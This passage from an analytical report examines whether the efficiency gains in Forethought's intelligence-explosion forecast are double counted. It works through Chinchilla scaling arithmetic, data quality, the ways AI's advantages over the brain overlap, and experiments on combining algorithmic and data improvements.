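Data quality enters the formula naturally as a factor on the amount of data. If each data point is q times as useful as an ordinary one, D data points do the work of qD:

error = E + A/N^α + B/(qD)^β

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, derive a law of this kind from the idea that noise reduces the effective size of a dataset. For example, if a learner has to sort things into two classes and a fraction η of the training labels are wrong, the effective amount of data is (1 − 2η)² times the actual amount. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the learner effectively has a quarter of the data, so correcting every label gives q = 4. To get q = 300 by correcting labels, about 47% of them would have to be wrong at the start, close to the 50% expected from random labelling (own arithmetic). A gain at the top of Forethought's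 3–300x range would therefore have to come from something other than removing errors, such as the better explanations and superhuman demonstrations that Forethought mentions.

If the brain's data is ten times better (q = 10), its data term falls from 1.24 to 0.65 and its reducible error from 1.25 to 0.66. A learner using ordinary data and the best split would need 1.3e19 FLOP to reach the original error and 8.3e20 FLOP to reach the new one. By this measure, tenfold better data is equivalent to 64 times more compute (own arithmetic).

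For a learner already at the best split, the same data cuts the computation needed by exactly a factor of 10. If D′ = qD is the effective amount of data, the error depends on N and D′ exactly as it used to depend on N and D. The computation, 6ND, equals 6ND′/q, so every combination of size and effective data, including the best one, takes 1/q as much computation as before. This argument doesn't depend on α, β or the other constants, and it also holds for the formula with the extra power k.

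So the value of better data depends on whether someone has already fixed the undertraining. I calculated the gains in the table, in OOMs, for both orders and for the mistake of measuring each gain on the original brain and then multiplying them.

| Method | Gain from rebalancing | Gain from tenfold better data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalance, then improve the data | 4.7 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Improve the data, then rebalance | 3.9 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
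| Measure each on the original brain and multiply | 4.7 | 1.8 | 6.5 |

Multiplying the separate gains overstates the total by 0.8 OOMs, a factor of about 6. When a learner is short of data, better data makes each data point easier to learn from and also makes the shortage less severe. Rebalancing also removes the shortage, so multiplying the gains counts the second benefit twice.

When the data term makes up nearly all of the reducible error, q-fold better data lowers that error by a factor of q^β. At the best split, lowering the error by a factor x takes x^((α+β)/(αβ)) times as much computation, so the better data is equivalent to q^((α+β)/α) times as much computation, or q^1.82 with the published exponents. After rebalancing, it is equivalent to only q times as much. Measuring the gain on an undertrained learner therefore exaggerates it by about 82% in OOMs. The other constants in the table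 of fits give exponents between 1.8 and 2.2 in place of 1.82.

The exaggeration therefore grows with the size of the claimed improvement. At q = 3, better data gives a gain of 0.9 OOMs for the undertrained learner and 0.5 after rebalancing. At q = 300, the gains are about 4.5 and 2.5 OOMs. Multiplying the separate gains then gives a total of 9.1 OOMs, whereas the law gives 7.1, so multiplying exaggerates the total a hundredfold (own arithmetic).

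### Which kind of gain is in the forecast?

Whether Forethought's own total contains this error depends on what its 3–300x means, and its description leaves room for more than one reading.

Perhaps 300x means that a person with ideal material could reach the same level of skill in 1/300 of the time. The size of the brain is fixed, so the person would need 1/300 as many data points and 1/300 as much computation. The multiplier then equals q, which is also the gain a well-balanced learner gets from better data, so it is correct to multiply it by the gain from fixing undertraining. The same is true if 300x is a judgement of how much more useful each data point could be.

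Alternatively, 300x may describe how much further a person would get in the same amount of study, converted into the computation normally needed for that much progress. This fits Forethought's total, which also holds computation fixed. But the person is an undertrained learner, so a 300x gain of this kind requires data only about 23 times better. For a learner with enough data, the same improvement is a 23x gain. The 3x at the bottom of the range likewise shrinks to about 1.8x. Correcting the product would then lower the top of the total by 1.1 OOMs and the bottom by 0.2 (own arithmetic).

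Forethought mentions that people learn much more efficiently when an outstanding communicator organises the material. Teachers and students would most likely notice this as time saved, which favours the reading with no overlap. But an interviewee asked to guess the "gain" from better data could have meant either thing, or a mixture of the two. The overlap between undertraining and data quality is therefore probably between zero and about one OOM at the top of the range.

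All this assumes that data quality simply multiplies the amount of data, and the evidence for that is limited. Subramanyam and colleagues tested their law on translation and ordinary language modelling, with three dataset sizes and seven levels of quality. They varied quality by adding noise, which is easier to control than the quality of an explanation. *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data* (2024) adjusts the number of tokens for quality in the same way, but predicts accuracy on reasoning tasks instead of error.

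There is some indirect evidence that data quality multiplies D. If it does, a developer with tenfold better data and the brain's 6e23 FLOP should train a network almost three times larger on about a third as many data points. The best ratio would fall from 93 data points per parameter to 12 (own arithmetic). Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study of DeepSeek's language models that also found that the best number of tokens per parameter was lower when the data was of higher quality.

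*Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), which describes small programming models trained on textbook-like material, argues that better data can dramatically change the shape of the scaling laws. If so, better data might change β, or let a small network learn what previously required a large one. The gain after rebalancing would then no longer be exactly q, and could be larger.

### Are synapses parameters, and seconds data points?

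The estimate for the brain relies on two counts that have no exact counterpart in a language model. The first is the number of synapses. The size term is so small that the storage capacity of a synapse hardly matters. If 100 synapses stored only as much as one parameter but still took the same amount of computation, the excess would still be 4.7 OOMs. The excess depends mainly on how much computation the brain performs for each data point. If only a tenth of the synapses took part in processing each one, the computation would fall tenfold and the excess would drop to 3.7 OOMs (own arithmetic). Mixture-of-experts models raise the same difficulty.

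The number of data points makes a similar difference. One a second may be too few, because a person listening to speech hears two or three words a second while also taking in sights, touch and movement. It may also be too many, because each moment is much like the one before, and a thousand nearly identical images teach less than a thousand different ones. The table shows the excess for three counts. In the third column, computation rises with the amount of data, as in C = 6ND. In the last, the brain's computation stays at Forethought's 1e24 FLOP, so the more data points there are, the less computation each one uses (own arithmetic).

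| Data points per second | Data points in 30 years | Excess if C = 6ND, in OOMs | Excess if C = 1e24, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e9 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1e10 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1e11 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

The last column fits better with the rest of the forecast, which compares AI with a brain that uses 1e24 FLOP in total. It is also far more sensitive to the assumed rate at which the brain takes in data. If that rate is 100 useful data points a second instead of one, most of the gain from fixing undertraining disappears. Forethought's range of 1–5 OOMs is wide enough to include all of these values, which is a point in its favour.

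### Does the law apply to brains at all?

Taken literally, the law implies that a human expert's brain learns as well as a 255-million-parameter language model. By the same formula, GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, has a reducible error of 0.31, a quarter of the brain's 1.25 (own arithmetic). Yet a human expert in 2020 could do a great deal of research that GPT-3 could not. The comparison isn't strictly fair, because the formula predicts error on text, and nobody has measured the brain's error on its own stream of experience in the same units. Using the formula's constants for a brain has the same problem.

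The constants may depend on the data as well as on the learner. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted how fast error falls with more data, using two properties of text: how quickly the relationship between two words weakens with distance, and how much easier the next word becomes to predict given more of the preceding text. Their predictions matched experiments on two collections of text. Sights, sounds and movements have different statistics, so a learner that takes in all of these could have a different exponent even if it worked just like a language model.

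The brain also lies far outside the range of the experiments. It has about 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. It also has only 0.00001 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, out of their main fit because the formula described them poorly. Some of these runs had errors up to 70% higher than models with similar computation. Including the five runs raises the excess only to 4.9 OOMs (own arithmetic), so the formula's failure in this region does not by itself make the gain smaller. But the calculation still extends the curve more than four OOMs beyond the point where it stopped fitting.

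Evolution is a further reason for doubt. By the formula, a brain with 1% of its synapses and the same experience would have a reducible error only 2% higher (own arithmetic). Animals' short lives explain why they don't get more data, but not why their brains have so many synapses. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so it would be strange for evolution to keep a hundred times more synapses than a short life could put to use. Perhaps the extra synapses serve some purpose that the formula leaves out, such as learning more from each experience.

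If brains learn more from each data point than language models do, the gain from fixing undertraining is smaller. Suppose a brain learns a thousand times as much from each data point, and that its learning algorithm would keep this advantage at any size. The brain would then be equivalent to a language model trained on 1e12 data points, and the excess would fall from 4.7 to 2.3 OOMs (own arithmetic). Teenagers learn to drive with 3–4 OOMs less data than self-driving systems, which suggests that an advantage of this size is possible.

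## Which advantages over the brain overlap?

The Chinchilla formula predicts a learner's error from its size and amount of data, and the extended version in the previous section adds data quality, but no such formula covers the other advantages. To find the remaining overlaps, we have to ask which advantages would change the same thing in a learner. In the comments on the LessWrong version of Forethought's paper, one reader suspected double counting in the model's parameters, but thought a closer look might change their mind. Neither that reader nor Forethought compared the advantages in pairs, so the comparisons below are original reasoning except where we cite a source.

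Double counting inflates the product of two gains by at most the smaller gain, even when they overlap completely. If one change does everything that another would do and more, making both changes helps only as much as making the larger one alone. For freedom from physical constraints (3–100x) and better learning algorithms (3–30x), complete overlap would remove a factor of 3 from the low end of the total estimate and a factor of 30 from the high end.

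### Relevant data and better data

Selecting by subject and selecting within a subject both save effort by leaving material out, so the two gains may overlap. A student does the first by dropping poetry to study machine learning, and the second by reading the best machine learning textbook instead of ten mediocre ones.

Forethought's wording avoids the problem because it applies the gain from better data to material that is already relevant. But the size of the gain is a guess, which may rest on comparing an ideal education with an ordinary one. Suppose an ideal course would make someone an expert in two years instead of twenty. If ten of the twenty years went to subjects irrelevant to the job, better material only cuts the other ten years to two, a gain of 5x rather than 10x. Multiplying the full 10x by the gain from relevance would count the ten irrelevant years twice.

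Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get from human experts and from things that humans have built. This ceiling helps to separate the two gains. Below it, developers can improve data by filtering out the worst of it, much as they would filter out irrelevant material. The gains therefore plausibly overlap at the bottom of the 3–300x range, where better data might just mean less bad data. At the top, much of the gain would have to come from superhuman demonstrations, which developers can't select from human material because they don't exist until an AI produces them.

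An experiment could test whether the gains from better data and from relevance overlap by improving the data in two collections, one general and one already restricted to relevant material. If the improvement gave the same multiplier in both, the gains would be distinct. If the multiplier were smaller in the restricted collection, some of the gain in the general collection would have come from relevance.

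Producing data above the ceiling also takes computation, which the multiplier leaves out. Forethought expects AI to spend a lot of scarce computation on thinking up demonstrations better than any in its training data. If the data is 300 times better but producing it takes nine times as much computation as learning from it, the net gain is only 30x (own arithmetic).

The relevance factor is a saving of time, so it can properly be multiplied by the gain from fixing undertraining. But getting both gains requires a great deal of relevant data. The well-balanced learner in the previous section needs about 3e12 data points, roughly 9,000 times as many as an expert takes in by studying 8 hours a day for 30 years (own arithmetic). The more strictly data is selected for relevance, the harder it is to find that much.

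A commenter on Forethought's LessWrong version argued that much recent progress came from having enough computation to use existing data, and that more researchers can't find another internet's worth of data. Davidson agreed that the lack of careful thought about data was one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He expected AI systems to build practice environments and write demonstrations themselves. He added that internet text is poorly targeted at many real tasks, so purpose-made material could be much better. If he is right, both gains are available, but only to a developer who can produce relevant data in bulk.

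### Physical constraints and better algorithms

Developers train neural networks with backpropagation, which works backwards from the output through every layer to calculate how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. A synapse has no access to such information, so a forecaster could count backpropagation either as an escape from physical constraints or as a better learning algorithm.

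Weight sharing has the same problem. A language model applies the same parameters at every position in a text, so what it learns about a word at the start of a sentence also applies at the end. The brain can't copy synapses from one place to another, so weight sharing is both an escape from a biological constraint and a better algorithm. Forethought's case for the gain from better algorithms also relies on a biological constraint, since it cites the genome's capacity of only about 1e9 bits.

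Of all the pairs, this one has the strongest case for overlap. The two gains would be distinct if one estimate compared the best algorithm that neurons could run with the one evolution found, and the other compared the best algorithm for computer chips with the best one for neurons. Multiplying them would then be correct, because the best algorithm for neurons appears in both comparisons and cancels out. Davidson's description of the algorithms factor as a catch-all for unlisted improvements also implies no overlap, since it excludes anything listed elsewhere. But estimating what remains requires first subtracting the listed improvements, and there is no sign that the interviewees did so.

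Researchers could test for overlap by training two groups of networks on the same data, one with a local learning rule and one with backpropagation, and then making the same improvement to both. If the improvement helped the networks with the local rule much more, some of its benefit would overlap with that of backpropagation.

Indirect evidence for better algorithms can also support more than one factor. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in an interview reposted by Digital Scholarship that the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, against about 100 trillion in the brain, yet knew far more than any person. He took this as a sign that they are much better at getting knowledge into their connections. But Forethought estimates that today's language models learn from 5–6 OOMs more tokens than a human ever processes. A network with fewer connections and vastly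 more data would hold more knowledge per connection even if its learning rule were no better. Hinton's comparison could therefore reflect a better algorithm, the brain's undertraining or both, so a forecaster shouldn't count all of it as evidence for each factor.

### Variation between humans

Combining the best human genetic variants would produce a better brain, but one still subject to biological constraints. No known mutation gives a person backpropagation or weight sharing, for example. The gain from combining variants therefore mostly doesn't overlap with the gain from escaping those constraints. Variants that make signals travel faster would be an exception, because Forethought lists slow signals as a constraint.

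The overlap with better algorithms is more likely. The genome specifies how the brain learns, so some of the variants that make people cleverer presumably improve the learning algorithm. If so, an estimate of the gain from the ordinary brain to the best algorithm that neurons could run already includes the gain from the best combination of human variants. Forethought calls the later gains "fundamental" improvements, which suggests that they start where human variation ends, but it doesn't state a starting point for the 3–30x range. Geneticists could help by sorting the relevant variants into those that change how synapses learn, how fast signals travel and how large the brain grows.

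If some people are cleverer because they have larger brains with more synapses, their brains also perform more computation. That part of the difference in ability isn't a gain in efficiency, so it doesn't belong in the 3–10x.

Brain size also matters for Forethought's conversion of 30 IQ points for each doubling of a lifetime's computation. By the Chinchilla formula, doubling the brain's experience would lower its reducible error by about 18% (own arithmetic), while doubling its synapses would lower it by only 0.1%. So if the brain is as undertrained as the largest factor on the list implies, the extra computation has to come from more experience, and differences in brain size should hardly affect intelligence. Evidence that brain size has a large effect would mean that the formula describes the brain poorly, which would put the gain from fixing undertraining in doubt. Such evidence would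 therefore weaken two of the seven factors.

### Does coordination belong in the product?

Copies of an AI could share their internal activations directly instead of putting everything into words. Forethought expects this to increase what large teams can achieve by perhaps 3–10x. Every other factor concerns what a single learner gets from its training. Faster sharing might help a team finish a project sooner without any member learning more efficiently.

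There is a case for including coordination in the product, because Forethought's simulation measures software by the number of equally useful parallel copies that a company could run on the same chips. If better coordination lets 1,000 copies do the work of 10,000, software has improved tenfold by that measure. The other factors, however, measure training efficiency. In estimating the returns to research, Forethought assumes that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to about two doublings of parallel copies, because the extra training also makes each copy more capable. At that rate, a 3–10x gain in a team's output from coordination is equivalent to only 0.25–0.5 OOMs of training efficiency, half the amount in the product (own arithmetic).

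Mixing up teams and individuals can cause larger errors. Forethought's example laboratory could run a million human-equivalents after a single training run of 1e28 FLOP. That run uses 10,000 times the 1e24 FLOP it takes to educate one person, but educating a million people separately takes 1e30 FLOP, so by that measure ASARA is already 100 times more efficient than humans (own arithmetic). ASARA has the advantage of copying a trained mind from the start, so this advantage adds nothing to the room for further improvement.

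Coordination improves learning if the copies train on each other's activations. One copy could learn to reproduce the internal state of another that is solving a problem, and that state would contain much more information than the written solution. But Forethought already counts demonstrations of superhuman performance under data quality, and an activation is a very detailed demonstration. So coordination either isn't a gain in learning efficiency or overlaps with better data. To show that it is a separate learning gain, an experiment would have to give learners the best possible written demonstrations and find that access to activations still reduced the training computation they needed.

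### The largest possible reduction

Adding up the overlaps of all the pairs would subtract too much, because it would count an inefficiency shared by three factors three times. The table instead shows the extreme case where the gains within each of two groups overlap completely, so it keeps only the largest gain from each group. Undertraining stays separate (own arithmetic).

| Source of gain | Bottom of range, in OOMs | Top of range, in OOMs |
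|---|---|---|
| Enough data | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Largest of relevance, better data and coordination | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Largest of physical constraints, variation and better algorithms | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| **Total with complete overlap** | **2.0** | **9.5** |
| Total with no overlap | 3.9 | 14.0 |

Assuming complete overlap is too extreme, since superhuman demonstrations offer more than relevance and fast signals are different from a clever learning rule. If half of each reduction were justified, the range would be about 3–12 OOMs. Forethought uses 4–10. It cuts the top from 14 to 10, almost as much as complete overlap within these groups would require, but leaves the bottom at 4, which complete overlap would halve.

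### Joining the two steps

The estimate measures how far ASARA falls short of the brain and then adds the brain's distance from effective limits. This looks odd because present-day AI already has several of the advantages counted in the second step. It uses backpropagation and weight sharing, and its developers choose a sensible balance between parameters and data. ASARA would presumably have these advantages too, yet Forethought assumes it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person.

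The brain must therefore have strengths that outweigh AI's advantages. If a good balance of size and data is worth 3 OOMs to AI and freedom from physical constraints is worth 1, the brain's own strengths must be worth 8, because it lacks both advantages and is still 4 OOMs ahead. The table shows each learner's score under these assumptions, using the middle of Forethought's 4–10 range as the distance from the brain to the limits (own arithmetic).

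| Learner | Brain's strengths | Advantages AI already has | Advantages neither has | Efficiency, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASARA | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Human brain | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Effective limits | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 |

The step from ASARA to the brain is 4 OOMs, and the step from the brain to the limits is 7. These add up to 11, the direct distance from ASARA to the limits. Adding the steps is valid even though ASARA already has some of the advantages counted in the second step.

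AI developers can't gain 3 OOMs by fixing undertraining, because their models aren't undertrained. On the table's figures, 8 of the 11 OOMs of headroom would come from discovering whatever makes the brain so good and building it into a machine. The list of seven advantages contains little information about what that might be.

All of this assumes that a single learner can have both the brain's strengths and the machine's advantages. But the brain may learn from little data because it is so large. Suppose that 5 of its 8 OOMs depend on having very many synapses for each experience. A learner with the best balance of size and data would lose those 5 OOMs, while an oversized learner would lose the 3 OOMs from good balance. Staying oversized loses less, so the limits fall from 15 to 12 and the headroom falls from 11 OOMs to 8 (own arithmetic). The total falls by the smaller of the two conflicting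 gains. Forethought's range for undertraining goes up to 5 OOMs, so this conflict could reduce the total by more than all the overlaps in either group above.

If ASARA follows the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 1e28 FLOP gives it about 9e12 parameters and 1.8e14 tokens. Compared with the brain, it then has about 11 times fewer parameters, does about 18 times less computation for each data point and needs about 180,000 times more data (own arithmetic). If size alone made the brain data-efficient, a network only 11 times smaller should have much of the same benefit, so the brain must be doing something else as well.

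Whatever makes the brain data-efficient could still require a large network. The brain has about 100,000 synapses per data point, by Forethought's counts. A learner that used the same computation with the best balance of parameters and data would have about 0.01 parameters per data point (own arithmetic). A method that stores each experience in its own synapses, so that new memories don't overwrite old ones, might work well at the brain's ratio and fail at the lower one. If researchers find an algorithm with the brain's data efficiency, they could test this by shrinking the network while adding data. The two steps can be added in full only if the smaller network keeps that efficiency.

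Forethought treats humans as proof that an algorithm can learn from as little data as a person does. The same argument appears in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. The article reports Davidson's optimism but says AI will probably need new paradigms to learn from less data. The human example shows that the brain's strengths are possible in a system with 1e14 synapses, but the second step of the estimate requires them to be possible in a network thousands of times smaller, which the example doesn't show.

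Matching humans on data would not necessarily mean matching them on computation either. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will become as data-efficient as people, and suggests other routes, including synthetic data that an AI generates from a small number of real examples. The AI could then learn a job from little real-world experience, but generating and studying the extra examples takes computation. The first step of the estimate measures computation, so a developer could match humans on data and still be several OOMs behind the brain on that measure.

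### Gains that could raise the total

Some corrections could raise the estimate. Forethought thinks some factors may exceed their upper figures, and gives physical constraints and fundamental improvements to the learning algorithm as examples. The case for overlap is strongest for these two factors, so raising both would also increase the amount that might be counted twice. But overlap can't cancel a gain that only one of them has. If freedom from physical constraints were worth 10,000x instead of 100x, the total would rise by 2 OOMs even if better algorithms added nothing further (own arithmetic).

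The relevance factor may also be too low, because Forethought describes it as "at least" 3–10x. A commenter on the LessWrong version made this point, and Davidson tried 16 OOMs as the upper limit beyond the brain, adding 2 OOMs to the full product of 14 in case some of the ranges were too low. He considered 16 reasonable, though it seemed too high to him.

The list may also omit some gains, such as those outside training efficiency, which Forethought's March 2025 note did not count. For example, a trained system might come to need less computation to run. This would matter to a company that wants more AI researchers from the same chips, but anyone adding it to training efficiency would first have to convert it, as with coordination. Practice in parallel also needs converting. Forethought points out that an AI could practise a new technique across thousands of copies at once. This saves calendar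 time, but the copies together may use as much computation as one copy practising for thousands of times longer.

Some of the advantages may reinforce each other, if each eases a bottleneck that limits the other. Superhuman demonstrations are a plausible example. A person may be unable to follow them, but a learner with a better algorithm could learn from them and go further. If the 3–300x estimate for better data is a judgement about human students, it would then be too low for an improved learner.

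A reinforcing effect doesn't always justify a larger total, though. AI that can generate good data would supply the trillions of relevant examples needed to train a well-balanced learner, but the calculation for undertraining already assumed that those examples were available at no cost. Generating them would make the calculated gain achievable but no larger.

Better algorithms could even leave AI with less relevant data for a time. AI systems are trained on millions of human-written posts and programs involving the Transformer, and a successor that an AI invented would have no such literature. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". AI could make up the loss by writing the missing material or by learning to manage with less, and Forethought expects only a fairly minor slowdown. But until then, AI would gain less from relevant data with the new algorithm than with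 the old one, so multiplying the full gains from algorithms and data would overstate the result.

Measurements of past progress are a poor guide to how algorithms and data interact, because they often combine the effects of the two. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that much of what researchers have recorded as algorithmic progress came from better data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes experiments that isolate the role of data in software gains. Training old and new algorithms on both old and new data would show how large each gain is alone, and whether the combined gain is larger or smaller than the product of the two.

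## Do efficiency gains multiply when they are measured in experiments?

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han described a small version of that experiment on Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public recipe for a language model (a network design plus its training settings) and one public collection of text, then trained models using combinations of the two. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest collection held only about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. The newest recipe came from OLMo-2, an open model, and the newest collection was a carefully filtered crawl of the web. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because errors on different texts aren't comparable.

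With a budget of 1e19 FLOP, the newest data gave a 12.0x gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave 3.7x. These multiply to 44x, but changing both at once gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. The product is therefore about three times too high, an interaction of −0.47 OOMs (own arithmetic). Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the gap, because even the low ends of the error bars on the two separate yearly gains, 1.19x and 1.45x, multiply to 1.73x, which is above the high end for the joint gain, 1.65x. But Patel and Han warn that the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars, because they could tune only a few settings.

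They nevertheless describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding one effect for each recipe and one for each collection explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But if effects add in benchmark points, the gains in computation multiply only where the score rises linearly with the logarithm of computation. The sum can also fit most of the 49 combinations and still be wrong about the newest recipe on the newest data. The joint gain of 15x is more direct evidence on whether to multiply.

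The shortfall doesn't prove that better data and better recipes overlap, though. Once the newest data has cut the computation twelvefold, the newest recipe is applied at about 8e17 FLOP instead of 1e19, and it adds only about 1.25x there (own arithmetic). Some of the gain may be missing because the recipe helps less in smaller runs, and Patel and Han think that many recipe improvements do depend on scale. Measuring the newest recipe on the oldest data at 8e17 FLOP would separate the two explanations. If the recipe gave 3.7x there too, the whole shortfall would come from overlap.

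### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues worked at a still smaller scale, with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, retuned the learning rate (which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters), and compared the computation needed to reach an error of 5.3. That target is easy, because a model with this error is about as uncertain as one guessing among 200 equally likely tokens (own arithmetic).

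The largest of these gains, 1.87x, came from rescaling the network's internal signals before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44x, and a newer activation function, the formula that determines how strongly each unit responds, gave 1.17x. Changing the learning rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

Gundlach and colleagues then built a "Retro" Transformer with the older version of all four components. Multiplying the separate gains gives a prediction that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but they measured 1.33 times. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older kind of network. The predicted gain was 21.7 times, and they measured 7.9 times. The table shows these results beside those from Dwarkesh Podcast. The last column and the totals in the last row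 are this report's own arithmetic.

| Comparison | Product of separate gains | Combined gain | Excess of the product, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retro to modern Transformer, from fitted curves | 3.55x | 1.33x | 0.43 |
| Retro to modern Transformer, from individual training runs | 3.55x | 2.7x | 0.12 |
| LSTM to modern Transformer, from fitted curves | 21.7x | 7.9x | 0.44 |
| Recipe and data, 2019 to 2025 | 44x | 15x | 0.47 |

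In OOMs, the combined gain of 7.9x is about two thirds of the predicted 21.7x. That ratio would be misleading as a general discount, because the entire shortfall comes from the four later components, which delivered less than a quarter of their predicted OOMs (own arithmetic). The predicted 21.7x is the product of 3.55x for those components and about 6x for the move from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. The components were added after that move, so the 6x carries over to the combined gain almost unchanged.

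The 1.33x result depends on the method. It is the distance between two curves fitted to many training runs, and the curves are so close together that small changes in either one can noticeably change the result. Recalculating the gain from the published constants, whose exponents are given to only three decimal places, yields about 1.0x (own arithmetic). When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, they found 2.7x. The separate gains also came from individual runs, so 2.7x is the fairer figure to compare with 3.55x, and the gap is much smaller.

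Differences in tuning may explain some of the rest. The Retro and modern Transformers each had a separate learning-rate search, with eight candidates at each of eleven sizes, while the models with one component replaced usually had three candidates. If a model that lacks a component also has a slightly wrong learning rate, it will do worse than it should, and the component will look more valuable than it is.

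The gains from adding components individually give another reason to prefer 2.7x. Removing components exaggerates their total gain when they depend on one another, as in the analogy of the modern car with a Model T engine. If the components interact only in pairs, the gains from adding each one alone to the Retro Transformer must multiply to the square of the combined gain, divided by 3.55. A combined gain of 1.33x gives 0.5x, meaning that the additions would on balance have halved the efficiency, while 2.7x gives about 2.1x (own arithmetic). A gain of 2.1x is easier to believe, since developers adopted these components because they helped.

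On that reading, the four components together give a slightly larger gain than the product of the gains each would give alone. In the estimate of headroom, a list of advantages over the brain resembles a list of additions to an old system, so the Transformer experiment gives no good reason to discount such a list. The 2019–2025 experiment does give a reason, if the 12.0x and 3.7x are gains over the same 2019 starting point.

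Gundlach and colleagues go back to multiplying when they need a total, combining their 7.9x with figures from other studies: 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The result is 75.8x for small training runs, but nobody has measured those four gains together.

### Game-playing programs

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, have been combining improvements for longer. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) started from DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen. It combined six of the many published extensions of DQN, each of which had helped on its own. The combined program matched DQN's best performance after 7 million frames of play, and within 44 million frames it overtook every earlier program in the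 comparison.

Hessel's team concluded that the six extensions were "largely complementary". But the team had picked extensions that dealt with different problems. For example, it included only one of the many that improve exploration. The result shows that carefully chosen improvements can be combined, but it is weak evidence about a list that nobody has checked for duplicates. The team also compared game scores, not the computation needed to reach a given score, so we can't use the result to calculate an interaction in OOMs.

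Short experiments can also mislead. Removing one of Rainbow's six extensions made no difference during the first 40 million frames, so a test that ended there would have shown no benefit from it. An extension's measured benefit also depends on the algorithm it is added to or removed from. In the small control problems tested in *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020), the extensions that helped DQN most when added were often different from those that hurt Rainbow most when removed. On Acrobot, for instance, prioritised replay (practising more on surprising experiences) was one of the two best additions to DQN but not one of the two most damaging removals from Rainbow.

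The gains from a later combination were less evenly spread. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) reports that a network design called Impala contributed far more than any other component. Adding Impala alone to Rainbow gave an average score of 6.3 on five games, where 1 is human level, and the full set of changes gave 7.7.

There is much less evidence about improvements that developers make after the main training run, as Davidson's team found in 2023. Language models have since improved a great deal through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but Forethought knows of no work that measures how the efficiency gain from this changes with computation. This kind of training seems to work badly in small models, which rarely solve a problem and so have few successes to learn from. That makes it difficult to run cheap experiments on how it combines with other gains.

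### A gain that grows with computation

The gain from the LSTM to the Transformer depends on the error threshold and the training budget. It is 7.9x at an error of 5.3 and 29x at a stricter threshold. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of about 77x for the training budgets of 2017 and 352x for 1.3e22 FLOP, the budget they use for 2023.

This is because the two networks improve at different rates. In the fits, the reducible error falls as C^-0.067 for the LSTM and C^-0.093 for the modern Transformer, where C is the training computation. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling each time the LSTM's computation rises tenfold (own arithmetic). The modern and Retro Transformers have nearly equal exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, so the gain between them changes much less.

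The efficiency gain from replacing Kaplan's way of dividing computation between model size and data with Chinchilla's also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula that gives a gain of 3.7x at 1.3e22 FLOP. The same formula gives 18x at 1e24 FLOP but about 1.0x at 1e19 (own arithmetic), so a developer who tested Chinchilla's rule at 1e19 would have found almost no gain.

Multiplying a gain measured at one scale by a gain from another can therefore give a total that is wrong at both. For example, the Transformer's gain of 7.9x comes from runs of around 1e15 FLOP, and the 18x gain for Chinchilla's rule is at 1e24 FLOP. Their product is about 140x. At 1e24 FLOP, this is far too low, because the Transformer's gain alone would be about 1,200x if the fitted curves still held (own arithmetic). At 1e15 FLOP, it is wrong because Chinchilla's rule doesn't give an 18x gain at that scale.

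Multiplying gains taken at the same nominal budget can still give the wrong total. Gundlach and colleagues multiply 352x for the Transformer, 3.7x for Chinchilla's rule and 2.6x for changes that don't depend on scale, and get a total of about 3,360x by 2023. If 352x means that a Transformer matches an LSTM that uses 1.3e22 FLOP, which is how they define such a gain, the Transformer itself needs only 3.7e19 FLOP. Chinchilla's rule is worth about 1.1x at that scale, so the total is closer to 1,000x. The 3.7x is right if 352x instead describes a Transformer that itself uses 1.3e22 FLOP (own arithmetic). The total therefore changes by a factor of about three depending on whether the budget is the LSTM's or the Transformer's.

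*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme case to show what may follow when computation stops growing. The usual model says that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the training computation. The alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

As long as A is smaller than T, the two models give the same result, and doubling A doubles capability. Once A reaches T, capability in one of them stays at T² until computation grows, however much algorithms improve. While T keeps growing ahead of A, nobody could tell the models apart by watching progress, but they make very different predictions for a fixed stock of chips.

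Scale dependence could also raise the estimate of future gains. Forethought points out that more computation could make new kinds of improvement available, so past gains at smaller scales may overstate or understate future ones. An improvement worth 3x today could be worth 100x in larger runs. A future AI company would then have larger gains to find, if it already had enough chips when the explosion began.

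### How the baseline creates or removes growth

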